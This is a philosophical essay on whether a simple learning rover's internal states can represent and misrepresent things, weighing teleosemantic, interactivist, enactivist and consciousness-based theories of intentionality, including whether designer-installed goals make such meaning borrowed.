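In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske adds the notion of function to his earlier theory of information. A state represents something if it has the function of indicating that thing. It acquires this function when learning gives it control over a movement because it indicates that thing. Once the state has this function, it can fail to perform it, so misrepresentation seems possible.

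The rover fits this description well. A 1.8-fold rise in brightness came to set K to 2 because, in that room, such a rise indicated something two advances ahead. But it indicated a lamp, a bright light and a charging place together. A rise in charge strengthened the connection, so there is a good case that the content is "place where charge rises". There is an equally good case that the job is to indicate bright light, and that bright light happened to be where the charging was.

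Dretske had already seen the problem in an example about bacteria. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that, in the northern hemisphere, steer them down and away from oxygen-rich surface water, which is dangerous to them. An experimenter can use a bar magnet to lead them up to it. The magnets may then misrepresent where the safe water is, or they may correctly represent the direction of the local magnetic field, which the experimenter has changed. Dretske's remedy was to require that the system have more than one way to detect the same object. If the rover could also find the lamp by its hum, a state that either light or sound could trigger would not be about light alone. A critic can answer that the state is about "light or hum". Dretske replied that a system able to keep learning new ways to detect the object has no fixed list of such alternatives.

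The drawback is that the simple rover may have no definite content. Strict indication is also hard to meet. If a torch had fooled the rover even once while it was learning, the rise in brightness would not have guaranteed a charging place, and so could not have acquired the function of indicating one.

Karen Neander's *A Mark of the Mental* (2017) gives the clearest support for "bright light". She holds that a sensory state represents what the sensory system has the function of responding to. Her main example is the toad, which has cells that respond to small, elongated things moving lengthwise. A toad will snap at a strip of cardboard that moves this way. On Neander's view, the cells represent something with that shape and motion, and the cardboard has both. A worm's food value does not affect the toad's eyes, so it is not part of what the cells represent. The rover's sensors likewise respond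 to a source of light, not to the charging that happens near it.

Neander can also explain why K isn't about the light at the sensor's surface. The system responds to the light's source by responding to that light, and not the other way round.

On this account, the rover represents the torch correctly, and its failure to charge needs a separate explanation. This seems acceptable in a theory of perception, because a person who sees a wax apple as round and red before biting into it has still seen its shape and colour correctly. But it means that K is wrong only when something like dust on a sensor interferes with detection, and never when the rover detects a light that is useless to it.

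### Millikan and Shea

Ruth Millikan explains a signal's content by looking at what uses the signal. *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content* (Mann and Pain, 2021) describes her theory, which starts with a signal passing between a sender and a receiver that have adapted to each other. The receiver's function determines what the signal ought to correspond to, and that state of affairs is the signal's content. For example, the function of the honeybee's dance is to guide worker bees to food or a nest site, and it does this by corresponding to the location.

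In the rover, the sender is the circuit that sets K, and the receiver is the part that drives the wheels. Both took their present form because the battery charged when they worked together. The receiver does its job when the rover makes K advances and ends at a place where the charge rises, so K represents that such a place is K advances away. K is therefore wrong in the cases of the torch and the lamp with the wrong bulb, but not in the case of the electric fire.

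The receiver also needs a clear floor and wheels that grip, so why isn't K about those? Millikan can reply that content depends on a rule that maps different signals to different states of affairs. When K is 1, the charging place should be one advance away, and when K is 3, it should be three. The floor must be clear whatever value K has. This good reply also explains why K represents a distance and not just that something is ahead.

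Many philosophers object to content that goes beyond what the senses can tell apart. On Millikan's theory, K is about charging places, although the light from a charging place is no different from the light from a torch. Likewise, a frog that fills up on pellets is wrong about food every time, although it cannot see the difference. Millikan accepts this, because her theory assigns content by what makes the receiver succeed.

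Nicholas Shea combines the two approaches in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). He starts with a system's task functions, which are outcomes it achieves from many starting points and in varied conditions. In the cases most relevant here, natural selection, learning or the system's own survival has also helped to stabilise these outcomes. He then asks which relations between internal states and the world explain the system's success, and prefers the one that explains it most directly.

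The rover reaches a charge of 80 from all over the room, even when a cleaner pushes it off course, and learning has preserved the acts that lead there. K correlates with the distance to a bright light, but this helps the rover only because charging happens near that light. K's correlation with the distance to a charging place explains the success directly. Shea's theory therefore seems to support the content "place where charge rises". It also explains the rover's failure with the torch, which happens because K is false.

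The result depends on how we describe the outcome. If the task is to stop one metre from the lamp, "lamp" is the better candidate for the content, and learning preserved that outcome too. There is some reason to prefer recharging as the outcome, since the charge caused the behaviour to be preserved, but in the rover's history stopping near the lamp and recharging always occurred together. Shea can accept some indeterminacy in simple systems. That seems more sensible than insisting that a machine with five acts must have contents as exact as the words we use to describe it.

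### Bickhard's anticipations

When K is at 2, the rover is ready to advance twice and wait, and part of this readiness is an anticipated rise in the charge reading. On Bickhard's theory, the state is true if the interaction would go that way, and false otherwise. With the torch, the state is false, and the reading of 27 gives the rover internal evidence that it is false.

The anticipated outcomes are internal states, such as a higher reading. The rover can anticipate them without already representing anything outside itself, which is how Bickhard tries to avoid the regress he found in theories of encoding. The light signal can lead to an anticipation without an engineer first specifying what the signal stands for.

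The theory needs much more to explain how an agent represents objects. The prediction "If I advance twice and wait, the reading will rise" doesn't mention a lamp. Bickhard follows the psychologist Jean Piaget in explaining the representation of an object as a stable web of possible interactions. A child can drop a toy block, chew it, turn it over and find it again tomorrow, and most of these possibilities remain when she leaves the room. The rover has almost no such web for the lamp.

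Internal outcomes cause a second difficulty. Suppose the charge meter drifts upwards while the rover sits in front of the torch. The rover gets the reading it anticipated, but its battery is still going flat. Bickhard can say that the anticipation presupposes suitable conditions in the environment, and that these do not hold. But then we must ask what those conditions are, and that is very close to the question about lamps, lights and charging places.

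### What MacKay's account gives

For MacKay, K's meaning depends on what K selects from the rover's range of readiness. K's content can therefore be no more exact than the differences in what the rover is ready to do, and each candidate can be tested against those differences.

No process in the rover would distinguish the electric fire from the lamp. The rover would approach both, wait beside both and strengthen the same connections. So there is little reason to think that K means "lamp", which is the engineer's word for the thing in the corner.

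Whether K represents "bright light" or "place where charge rises" depends on how the rover evaluates the outcome of its approach. A rover that waits beside any bright light until its battery is flat treats the torch and the lamp alike, so "bright light" describes its readiness well. In a second rover, the supervisor ends the wait if the charge hasn't risen after a minute, lowers the weight of that approach and starts a new search. Even before it meets a torch, this rover is ready to respond differently to lights that charge it and lights that don't. It is much more plausible that its K represents a place where the charge rises, even though the circuit that sets K is the same in both machines.

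MacKay's *Conscious Agency with Unsplit and Split Brains* gives a further reason for looking beyond the sensors. MacKay notes that a blind man with a cane perceives the world at the tip of the cane, not in his palm, and explains this by feedback loops of evaluation that extend into the world where the person is acting. The example concerns conscious experience, so it proves nothing about a rover, but the rover's feedback loop has a similar structure. It runs through the place where the rover's panel charges, and the light at the sensors is only one stage in it.

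This answer makes content depend on the whole evaluative system. If the engineer installs a supervisor, K's meaning changes slightly, even though the counter stays the same. This is a mild form of the holism that already affected messages. It seems tolerable, because the new supervisor changes what the rover will do after K has led it somewhere useless.

### Which errors the rover can detect

In front of the torch, the rover's forecasts of brightness all come true, so nothing prompts the organiser to correct K. The evidence of error comes from the charge meter. A rover that does not use that evidence is wrong only from an onlooker's point of view, much as the drinks machine makes mistakes only by its owner's standards. If the missing charge changes what the rover does next, the failure counts as a failure within the system.

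The rover still has to find out what went wrong. A flat charge reading could mean that the light is useless, the panel is dirty or the battery is worn out. If the supervisor lowers the weight of the lamp routine when the real fault is a dirty panel, it will unlearn something correct. The rover can test for this by driving back to a light that has charged it before. If the charge rises there, the panel and battery are working, and the torch was the problem. This test requires a memory of earlier successes and an order of search, and it comes closer to correcting a false belief than anything a simple feedback loop does.

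The rover's tests will miss some errors, such as a wrong reading from a stuck battery meter. The engineer might add a second check on the battery, such as wheel speed, but that could fail too.

Bickhard considers it essential that a system can detect its own errors, while Millikan's theory allows a signal to be false even if its user never finds out. Requiring detection in every case would be too strong. Someone misled about Napoleon by a forged document may never discover the mistake, but she still has a false belief of her own. It seems enough that the system can detect and correct some errors of the relevant kind. The standard then operates inside the system, and particular states can fail to meet it without anyone noticing.

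### Truth or mere direction

Even with a standard of this kind, K might be directed at charging places without being true or false about them. The philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin think teleosemantics can establish no more than this. As Mann and Pain describe their view, simple minds respond to particular things, and evolution may have shaped the states that guide these responses, but those states don't represent the world as being one way rather than another. Hutto and Myin believe a creature needs social practices to represent the world in that way.

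Hutto and Myin's argument sets two requirements for content. A state with content must be capable of being true or false, and it must present its object in a particular way, as "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" present the same planet differently. Mann and Pain accept the first requirement and argue that Millikan's theory meets it. Hutto and Myin assume that teleosemantics has only correlation and function to work with. Mann and Pain think this is true of Neander's theory, and possibly of Dretske's, but not of Millikan's. A correlation is a statistical relation between types, such as the relation between the number of rings in trees and their age. A correspondence holds between one particular tree's rings and its age. Millikan's rule specifies which correspondence a particular signal ought to have, and the signal is false when it doesn't have it.

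They reject the second requirement. Millikan's explanation of how someone can fail to realise that Hesperus is Phosphorus doesn't use ways of presenting an object. This may be right, but it doesn't solve the torch problem. If the charging place is also under the clock, nothing in the rover could represent it as the charging place but not as the place under the clock, and that may not matter much. But "bright light" and "place where charge rises" differ in truth value when the torch is there. A theory that provided no way to choose between them would leave K without definite truth conditions, however it explained the Hesperus case.

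A harder test is a state that is useful even though it is usually false. Suppose a rover with a low battery treats every faint glimmer as a charging place three advances away, but only one glimmer in ten is the lamp. Each trip uses 3 points of charge, and finding the lamp gains 50, so the average gain per trip is 0.1 × 50 − 3 = 2 points. Learning would preserve this habit, although nine trips in ten fail. Hutto and Myin could say that the state only sends the rover towards glimmers, and that we add the label "false". Millikan would reply that the habit survives because, on one trip in ten, there is a charging place three advances away. Whether that condition holds explains why a trip succeeds or fails.

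This is a fairly good reason to give the state truth conditions, but "worth a look" would also fit its role, and would be true every time. Evaluation could help to decide between the two readings. If the rover acts differently when it has strong evidence of a charging place, for instance by postponing its search for other lights, then it has one state for a probable charging place and another for a mere chance. Without such a difference, the weaker description, "worth a look", is safer.

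Philosophers also disagree about how much truth conditions would show. Piccinini, in *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality*, is optimistic about theories in which mental states are internal representations with the right functional roles. He argues that much intentionality is unconscious and that a theory should start there. He also claims that functional-role theories can explain misrepresentation. He has proposed that when people deliberately represent false or non-existent things, the brain recombines existing representations and tracks how far the result departs from its background model of the world. The rover does something faintly similar when it disconnects its wheels and runs its routine for each lamp. Calling the unused run a mistake would be odd, since the rover wasn't treating it as a report of where it was going.

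In a reply, Angela Mendelovici doubts that this is progress on intentionality itself. She and David Bourget distinguish the "hard" problem of explaining the aboutness we notice in thinking that 2 + 2 = 4, or in seeing a blue cup, from "easier" problems about the representations that brain scientists describe. They argue that features such as misrepresentation can occur without that aboutness, so finding misrepresentation in a system doesn't show that the system has it. Mendelovici warns that a theory that starts from unconscious states may turn out to be about something other than intentionality.

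Mendelovici is right that an ability to be wrong does not by itself make the rover's states the same kind of state as a person's thoughts. But the torch case concerned only whether K could be wrong about a charging place by a standard that operates in the rover. If the rover gives up on the torch and looks for another light, there is good reason to think K can be wrong in that way, whether or not seeing a blue cup involves something more.

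## Whether goals installed by a designer make the meaning borrowed

A rover that gives up on the torch and looks for another light applies a standard to its own states, but an engineer gave it that standard. She wired the charge meter to the supervisor, set the one-minute limit, and decided that charge should matter rather than warmth. The owners of the drinks machine also supplied its standard, which is why its aboutness was called derived. Perhaps the rover's aboutness is derived too, and the engineer was only more thorough in supplying the standard.

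### The objection

The argument against the rover has three premises:

1. K represents a charging place only because the rover has a norm on which reaching such a place counts as success.
2. The rover has that norm because the engineer chose it.
3. If a state has its content because of a norm that somebody chose, the state borrows its content from that person.

If all three premises are true, K borrows its content from the engineer. MacKay's account of evaluation implies something like the first premise, and the second is true of every rover so far. The third conflates two relations. An engineer may cause a norm to exist, as a teacher causes a pupil's belief, or the norm may consist in what she wants from the machine.

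We can separate these by supposing that the engineer changes her mind without altering the machine. If she decides that the rover is really a clock-finder, because a clock hangs above the lamp, the rover still abandons lights that don't charge it and still doesn't respond to the clock. The drinks machine's owners, by contrast, can change which of its acceptances are mistakes just by changing what they want.

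Sheepdogs are a good reason to reject the third premise as it stands. Shepherds bred the urge to circle and gather sheep into their dogs for the shepherds' purposes. Yet when a collie watches a ewe break away from the flock, its perception is about the ewe, and nobody thinks that meaning is borrowed from a breeder. The critic therefore has to find some other difference between the collie and the rover.

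### Dennett's coin detector and sleeping traveller

Dennett doubts that there is a deep difference between borrowed and original meaning. In "Evolution, Error and Intentionality" (1987), he asks when a drinks machine's accepting state stops meaning "U.S. quarter". Suppose the machine has a counter that isn't reset when the machine goes to Panama. Dennett thinks nothing in the counter or the circuits determines whether accepting the first balboa is correct or a mistake. That depends on whether somebody selected the machine for its ability to detect balboas. If the local soft-drink franchise did, the first acceptance is correct. If the machine arrived by accident, its state means nothing until somebody selects it to detect balboas.

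When Dennett proposed discussing a case like this, Fodor replied that it was irrelevant, because artefacts have only derived intentionality. Dennett's other thought experiment is meant to challenge that reply. Someone wants to see the twenty-fifth century and arranges to sleep in a capsule until 2401. A fixed shelter couldn't move if somebody built a motorway through it, so the traveller builds a robot to carry the capsule, find energy and avoid danger. Although the robot exists only to protect the sleeper, nobody can steer it for four centuries, so it has to set its own subsidiary goals, learn from errors and bargain with rival robots. Another robot might persuade it to take up a project that destroys it.

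Anyone who denies original intentionality to all artefacts must say that this robot only seems to plan. Dennett then borrows Richard Dawkins's description of organisms as survival machines for their genes. Natural selection built us to preserve our genes, much as the traveller built the robot to preserve himself. Dennett argues that if the robot's intentionality is derived for that reason, ours is too.

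The comparison is a good argument against the idea that a system can't have meaning of its own just because it is an artefact. It doesn't show that the meaning of human thoughts is borrowed, because meaning can only be borrowed from something that already has it. Dennett holds that genes can't represent anything and that natural selection recognises good designs without representing them. If human intentionality comes from a process that has no contents, it is original in Speaks's sense, since no other intentional phenomenon explains it. Dennett prefers to say that natural selection has the original intentionality, but the difference seems to be only in wording.

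A critic might argue that the robot's meaning is borrowed and ours is not, because the traveller had purposes and natural selection had none. The problem is that this would separate two identical robots if a traveller built one and the other somehow evolved. In 2300 they would meet the same dangers with the same plans, but only the evolved robot's plans would be about anything in their own right, and that difference would depend entirely on what somebody had in mind three centuries earlier.

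Dennett also argues that a designer's intentions don't settle what a thing is for. Someone might try to make a pocket watch and produce a useless watch that is an excellent paperweight. Dennett thinks that what an object does well is often a better guide to its purpose than its maker's plan. If he is right, the engineer's plan for the rover probably doesn't fix K's meaning.

Dennett also claims that there is often no fact about exactly what a state means, but this is a separate issue from whether its meaning is borrowed. He imagines a tribe that uses the word "glug" for the explosive gas in its marshes, which has always been methane. When visitors show the tribe acetylene and its members call it glug, Dennett thinks nothing settles whether they are wrong. Even so, the tribe doesn't borrow the word's meaning from the visitors. Likewise, K can have its content without help from the engineer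 even if that content is somewhat indeterminate.

A more drastic reply is that the engineer's thoughts have no content either, so there is none to borrow. Veit (2022), in *Revisiting the Intentionality All-Stars*, argues that philosophers should take seriously the view that nothing has content, including thoughts and sentences. He points to decades of failed attempts to explain content in natural terms. Those failures are some reason to doubt that content exists, but if it doesn't, the question of whether an artificial agent's meaning is borrowed no longer arises. Veit also describes philosophers who locate original intentionality in the shared practices of a community. On their view, a person's norms come from other people too. They exclude a solitary robot because it belongs to no community, not because it has a designer, and they would exclude a solitary human for the same reason.

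### What learning adds

Dretske thought an artefact's history could determine whether its meaning is borrowed. In a letter that Dennett quotes, he says we could create an artefact that *acquired* original intentionality, but not one that had it at the moment of creation. On this view, what the robot learns in its first years of service can have a function that nobody assigned, whereas anything its engineers planned for has only an assigned function.

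Two rovers both set K to 2 when brightness rises 1.8-fold. An engineer worked out the geometry and wrote this rule into the first rover, while the second learned the setting from charging. Dretske would count only the learned setting as having a function of its own. On Shea's theory, too, learning can stabilise an outcome and so give the rover a task that doesn't depend on anyone's plan.

The critic will answer that the engineer chose the reward by deciding that a rise in charge strengthens connections, and that learning only worked out the details. This is true, and the choice affects what the rover's states are about, since a rover rewarded for warmth might have states about radiators. But parents who praise a child for naming birds also choose what to reward, and the child's recognition of a wren is still the child's own. The critic may say that praise works because the child already wants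 it, whereas the rover doesn't want charge. That is a fair point, but it concerns what makes a reward matter to a learner rather than who chose the reward.

Fodor objected that Dretske needs a sharp line between a period of learning, in which a state acquires its meaning, and a later period in which the state can be wrong. Nothing marks the end of the learning period. The rover never stops adjusting its weights, so any line would be arbitrary.

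Dennett adds that the same argument should apply to natural selection. A newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest without having learned to. If trial and error during one life can give a state a function, trial and error over many generations should too. Dretske replied that there are no innate beliefs, which is hard to accept. Millikan and Shea avoid this conclusion by letting natural selection confer functions as well.

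Their more generous view makes it harder to deny that designed agents have meaning of their own. Suppose the engineer builds fifty prototypes with random wiring, keeps the one that reaches the lamp most often, and copies it. Like the cuckoo's wiring, the copied wiring is there because of what it did, even though she chose it. The theorist can reply that her purposes explain why reaching the lamp mattered. But the shepherd's purposes also explain why herding mattered in the collie's ancestors, so the reply would apply to the collie too.

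### Whether training is a kind of selection

The rover's trial-and-error learning resembles natural selection quite closely. Engineers train most modern neural networks differently, by gradient descent. This method calculates how a small change to each adjustable number, or weight, would affect the network's error, then changes every weight in the direction that reduces the error.

Suppose the rover calculates K from a single weight w, using K = wx − 1, where x is 3 when the brightness rises from 9 to 16. The lamp is two advances away, so the right value of w is 1. A trainer supplies the correct answer, T = 2, and measures the error as L = ½(K − T)². Gradient descent then makes the change

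w → w − η(K − T)x,

where η sets the size of each step. Let η be 0.1 and let w start at 0.5.

| Step | w | K | K − T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| After one change | 0.95 | 1.85 | −0.15 |
| After two changes | 0.995 | 1.985 | −0.015 |

If selection requires a population of variants, gradient descent isn't selection, because no rovers compete here and the procedure doesn't compare several values of w to find the best one.

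It is less clear that a function requires such a population. On the theories of Dretske, Millikan and Shea, a state has a function only if it is there because of what it does. The weight w ended up close to 1 because values close to 1 make K closely match the distance. If moving towards 1 had made K less accurate, the same procedure would have moved w the other way. This seems to be the right kind of explanation for a function, even though a calculation has replaced competition within a population.

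Training doesn't give a function to every part of a network. Some weights start at random values and never affect the error, so training doesn't change them. Other features are side effects of useful changes, much as the sound of a heartbeat is a side effect of pumping blood. Anyone who claims that training gave a state a function has to show that training preserved the state because of an effect it has.

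The source of the error signal also matters. Suppose the trainer miscounts and labels every lamp one advance too far away. In the example, T becomes 3 and training drives w to about 1.33. K will then be 3 when the lamp is two advances away. This is the wrong distance, but training rewarded it because it matches the trainer's labels perfectly. A rover that learned from its own charge would be less likely to settle on this value of w, because an extra advance takes it into the base of the lamp.

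Training on people's verdicts can produce states whose function is partly to match those verdicts. This affects what the states are about, but it doesn't make their meaning borrowed. If the trainer later admits the miscount, w stays at 1.33 and its training history doesn't change. A pupil who learned the wrong date from a careless teacher is in a similar position.

A trained network may nevertheless have a function without having a norm that it applies to itself. If the trainer freezes w and removes the error calculation, K can still fail to do what training preserved it for, but nothing in the rover will treat this as a failure. If an engineer added a supervisor that checks K against the charge meter, the rover would have a working standard, even if it had never learned anything.

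### When the system's own existence is at stake

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that a target-seeking torpedo has no concern for the outcome, though its sensors and steering may work together well. He considered this lack more basic than the lack of a learning history. A machine exists whether it is running or idle. "The organism has to keep going, because to be going is its very existence," Jonas wrote. In *Enactive artificial intelligence*, Froese and Ziemke (2009) build on his argument and hold that a system's goals are its own only if its activity keeps the system in existence, under conditions that would otherwise break it up.

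Tik-Tok, a copper man in L. Frank Baum's Oz books, thinks, speaks and moves by clockwork but can't wind himself up. When he runs down, he is still Tik-Tok, and somebody can wind him again. Kyambadde (2023) discusses Tik-Tok in *Replicating cognitive self-sufficiency to realize computational self-sufficiency in Artificial General Intelligence models*, but proposes that a designed machine could ground its computation in underived meaning if it reproduced certain functions that experience serves for us, including connecting thought to the world and controlling action.

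Froese and Ziemke deny that engineers can solve the problem by adding a "value" system. One robot they discuss has two inputs labelled hunger and thirst. These inputs affect what the robot does, but they think only an observer would call them motives. In their view, such additions only complicate the route from sensors to motors. The same objection would apply to the rover's supervisor.

Some researchers look for a property they call constitutive autonomy. In a living cell, chemical reactions make the membrane, and the membrane keeps the reacting chemicals from drifting apart. The reactions and the membrane depend on each other and together form a distinct unit. Mossio and Bich (2014) similarly argue that living things have purposes because their activity helps determine the conditions of their own existence. They add that not every circular process qualifies.

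By itself, this gives only a crude norm, since every event that doesn't destroy the system is equally good for it. Froese and Ziemke therefore also require adaptivity. The system must register whether it is drifting towards the limits of what it can survive, and turn back before it reaches them. They use an earlier definition of adaptivity by Di Paolo, whose *Robotics Inspired in the Organism* (2010) likewise connects agency with a system's regulation of its interactions with its environment by its own norms.

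This view is attractive largely because nobody can reassign the norm. Froese and Ziemke consider a robot that must keep moving about on a table without falling off. An experimenter could add the rule that it must stay on the left half. Crossing the middle would then be a failure, but it would make no difference to the robot. A leaking membrane makes a difference to a cell whatever a biologist wants. The present rover is more like the robot, because a flat battery leaves it idle but undamaged until somebody charges it.

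It is harder to see why a state needs this kind of stake to be about something. Froese and Ziemke acknowledge that their claim about meaning and precarious existence doesn't strictly follow logically, and ask readers to judge it by how well it fits the rest of their theory. Their complaint about value systems also applies more widely than they suggest, because a cell's regulation also consists of further steps in a causal chain. If extra steps can't produce concern in a rover, we need to know why they can in a cell. The fact that the cell would otherwise die explains why the steps matter to its survival, but not why any of them is about food.

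Survival is also a poor guide to what many states are about, as Ava's idle knowledge of Napoleon showed. A soldier may also knowingly die for a cause. Defenders can reply that survival provides only the earliest norms, from which others develop. Di Paolo asks whether habits might be autonomous in their own way, above the level of the organism. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, examine the proposal that stable, self-sustaining patterns of sensing and moving could ground an artificial agent's values and norms.

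Barandiaran and Rama's account of norms in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness* treats error as a breakdown of coordination among an agent's goals and its ways of acting. Their example is a well-known infant mistake. A baby who has repeatedly found a toy at place A watches somebody hide it at place B, then reaches for A again. On their account, the mistake is a conflict within the baby's own goals and habits, so whether it counts as a mistake doesn't depend on what evolution selected the behaviour for.

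An engineer could give the rover something similar. Suppose its lamp routine weakens by a tenth each day unless a successful run restores it. The routine then lasts only as long as it keeps working, although the rover's metal and wiring are in no danger. This would give the habit itself a norm. But someone who doubts that the charge meter gives the rover any concern is unlikely to think that a fading number does.

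### Three rovers compared

Comparing three rovers makes the disagreements easier to see. The engineer writes all the rules for the hand-set rover, including the target of 80. The trained rover learns its behaviour from rises in charge. The self-maintaining rover's seals wear out within days, and its memory fades unless something rewrites it. It uses its own power to make new parts from scrap, and if it stops for a week, it falls apart into a heap of parts.

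| View | Hand-set rover | Trained rover | Self-maintaining rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| The designer objection | borrowed | borrowed | borrowed, if an engineer planned it |
| Dennett | derived, as ours is | derived, as ours is | derived, as ours is |
| Dretske | borrowed | intrinsic, for what it learned | intrinsic only for what it learned |
| Shea | no content from learning or survival | intrinsic, because learning stabilised the outcome | intrinsic, because survival can also stabilise outcomes |
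| Froese and Ziemke | borrowed | borrowed | a candidate, if it produces and regulates itself |
| MacKay's account, judged by present operation | intrinsic if it evaluates and corrects its states | intrinsic on the same condition | intrinsic on the same condition |

Whether the third machine would satisfy Froese and Ziemke depends on details. A robot that replaces its worn parts from a shelf is only doing maintenance, whereas they want the system's processes to produce one another and so produce the system. They also think an engineer can't assemble such an agent and should instead create conditions in which one forms itself. In their view, artificial evolution doesn't meet this requirement because it must start with individuals that a designer has specified, at least roughly.

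This is hard to reconcile with their claim that whether a system is living depends on what kind of system it is, not on where it came from. If an engineer assembled a self-producing cell molecule by molecule, it would count as living as soon as it was working, however much of it she had planned. The objection to the ordinary rover must then be that the finished machine has nothing at stake, not that somebody designed it.

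### A copy with no past

Suppose lightning strikes a scrapyard and happens to assemble an exact copy of the trained rover. The copy has the same weights and the same supervisor, but no engineer made it and it has never encountered a lamp. Philosophers usually discuss a human version, Donald Davidson's Swampman, a double of a man that lightning creates in a swamp. Someone places the copy in the room, four metres from the lamp. It advances, and K goes to 2.

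The designer objection can't apply to the copy, because it had no designer. For Dretske and Millikan, however, K has no content yet, because nothing has selected or trained it to give it a function. Shea's theory gives the same result for any content that depends on past learning. If the lamp fails, the copy will still advance twice and stop in the right place, and we would explain this by K's match with the distance, as we do for the original rover.

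A defender of the historical theory can accept that explanation and add that only the original's match is more than luck. Past success explains why the original has a counter that follows the distance, while nothing explains why the copy has one. That difference is real, but it concerns how the counter came to exist. After an hour of successful charging, the copy will have a history too, and the theory implies that K acquired its content at some point during that hour, although the copy worked the same way throughout. Fodor's complaint about the missing whistle applies here as well.

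History seems to matter more for the drinks machine because nothing in its present operation favours quarters over balboas. It accepts both and does nothing further with the result, so only its past or its owners could determine which acceptances are mistakes. The copied rover, by contrast, is as ready as the original to abandon lights that don't charge it, and would do so on its first evening.

### What MacKay's account requires

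On MacKay's definition of meaning, the copy's states have the same contents as the original's, because the two rovers have the same range of readiness. His account also treats their evaluation alike, because he distinguished a thermostat from an autonomous organism by who sets the priorities while the system operates. His account therefore allows a designer to install the goal, provided that the goal guides action and the system itself uses results to correct its states and, to some extent, its priorities.

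MacKay's 1950 talk allowed that an artefact could form its own purposes, even though somebody would have to build it. Being built therefore does not by itself make a rover's intentionality "contrived" rather than "intrinsic" in his sense. The twenty-questions code is contrived because its links to facts depend on the designer's list, whereas the rover's links would go on working, and changing, if the engineer left.

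On this view, the hand-set rover can have intrinsic content too, provided it has the supervisor and uses the charge reading to correct itself, so learning is not essential. Learning still makes a practical difference, because a rover that learns can correct many more of its states, including rules the engineer got wrong. If a hand-set rover can correct K but not the rule behind it, a mistake in the rule will keep causing errors.

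Leaving out history creates a problem. Suppose the wire from the charge meter to the supervisor breaks, and the rover waits beside the torch until its battery is flat. We want to say that the supervisor has malfunctioned and that K is false. But if only present readiness counts, the rover is now a machine that waits beside bright lights, and "bright light" is a good interpretation of K. Saul Kripke, whom Dennett quotes, argued that whether a machine has malfunctioned depends on the program its designer stipulated, and is not a property of the machine as a physical object. A historical theory could instead appeal to the function for which learning or selection had preserved the wire.

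MacKay's account can handle this case only if something else in the rover still registers the failure. If a higher level records that approaches to light no longer end in a charge, and starts searching for the cause, the wait counts as a breakdown by the rover's own standard. If no such level exists, the account implies that the break has changed what K means. That may be acceptable for a machine this simple, but it would be much less so for a person with brain damage, whom we would ordinarily describe as making mistakes about the same things as before.

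## Whether aboutness requires consciousness or an observer

The account of the rover doesn't require it to be conscious. Some philosophers conclude that K can't be about a charging place, whatever it makes the rover ready to do. Others object that goals and contents belong to an observer's description of a machine, so looking for them inside the rover is a mistake. MacKay thought that a mechanical description and a description in terms of goals could both be true of the same system, and he left open whether a machine could be conscious.

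### Searle's connection principle

In a 1990 article, "Consciousness, Explanatory Inversion, and Cognitive Science", John Searle argued that a state has original aboutness only if it is conscious or could in principle become conscious. He called this the connection principle. His argument depends on what he called aspectual shape, the particular way in which a thought presents its object. Someone who has never heard of H₂O can want water without wanting H₂O, though the same glass would satisfy either desire. In outline, the argument is:

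1. Any state that has original aboutness has an aspectual shape.
2. Facts about behaviour and nerve cells don't settle what that shape is, since a thirsty man reaches for the same glass either way.
3. While a state is unconscious, there is nothing to it except nerve cells and their activity.
4. So an unconscious state has an aspectual shape only because it can cause a conscious thought with that shape.

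Ava's belief about Jospin passes this test while she is asleep, because she can think about him when she wakes. The rover is probably never conscious of anything, and if so, K fails the test. Searle would say the rover only behaves as if it represented a charging place.

Step 2 is doubtful. A man who wants water and has never heard of H₂O may walk past a bottle labelled "H₂O", so wanting water and wanting H₂O make people ready for different acts, even if both desires lead to the same glass today. Searle could answer that no amount of readiness fixes the shape exactly. But then step 4 has a similar problem, because a state's power to cause a conscious thought is also a fact about nerve cells. A state can also cause a thought without sharing its content, as when lack of sleep makes people think about coffee. The principle seems to need an unconscious state that already has the right content,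 in which case the conscious thought can't supply that content.

### Perceiving without awareness

Studies of unconscious perception provide the best evidence against the principle. In 1991 Melvyn Goodale, David Milner and colleagues described a woman, D.F., who could not recognise shapes after carbon monoxide poisoning. She could not report how a slot in front of her was tilted, but when the researchers asked her to post a card through it, she turned the card to the right angle as her hand approached. Her brain apparently represented the tilt well enough to guide her hand, but she could not become conscious of that representation by trying.

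Searle can say that this is only a mechanism for turning the wrist, but that is harder to say about an experiment that Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues published in 1998. Volunteers judged whether a number was larger or smaller than 5 just after another number had flashed for 43 milliseconds, hidden by strings of letters shown before and after it. They did not report seeing the hidden number, yet they answered faster when it was on the same side of 5 as the number they were judging. It made little difference whether the numbers were written as digits or words. In 2001 Lionel Naccache and Dehaene found the effect even with hidden numbers the volunteers had never judged, so the volunteers could not simply have learned to connect a shape with a button. The unconscious state seems to have represented how large the number was.

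Searle could accept this result, because the volunteers would have seen the same number consciously if it had stayed on the screen. So the number experiments show that unconscious content can be quite abstract, but D.F. is the better counterexample to the principle. The philosopher Ian Phillips disputes much of this evidence, suggesting that people who deny seeing something may have had a faint experience they weren't confident enough to report.

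Even if the evidence stands, all of it comes from people who are conscious of other things. It therefore shows that a *state* can have content without being conscious, but not that a *system* that is never conscious can have such states, as the rover would have to. Those who think aboutness requires consciousness still have to explain how D.F.'s awareness of, say, the researcher's voice could help make another of her states be about the tilt of a slot. If they appeal to how that state guides her hand, their explanation would apply to the rover too.

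### Phenomenal intentionality

Defenders of phenomenal intentionality think consciousness is the source of all original aboutness. Terence Horgan and John Tienson gave an influential defence of this view in 2002, and Angela Mendelovici, who criticised Piccinini's approach, also defends a version of it. Suppose a brain has spent its whole life in a vat, with a computer supplying exactly the experiences you have had. It now seems to the brain that a red apple is on a table in front of it. The experience is false, but it still presents the world as being a certain way, even though the brain has never interacted with an apple. So the experience itself, rather than causes or past success, seems to provide at least some of its content.

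The view also offers an answer to the problem of indeterminate content. W. V. Quine pointed out that a foreigner's use of a word for rabbits might fit "rabbit" and "undetached part of a rabbit" equally well. Yet when you think about a rabbit, you seem to know that you are not thinking about a part of one. If consciousness settles what your thought is about, the rover's lack of it would explain why K's content was so hard to determine.

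But a feeling of meaning something definite doesn't always settle what we mean. Members of Dennett's imaginary tribe, who called their marsh gas "glug", may have felt sure what the word meant before anyone showed them acetylene, but that feeling could not settle whether acetylene was glug. The vat argument supports the claim that consciousness is enough for some aboutness better than it supports the claim that aboutness requires consciousness.

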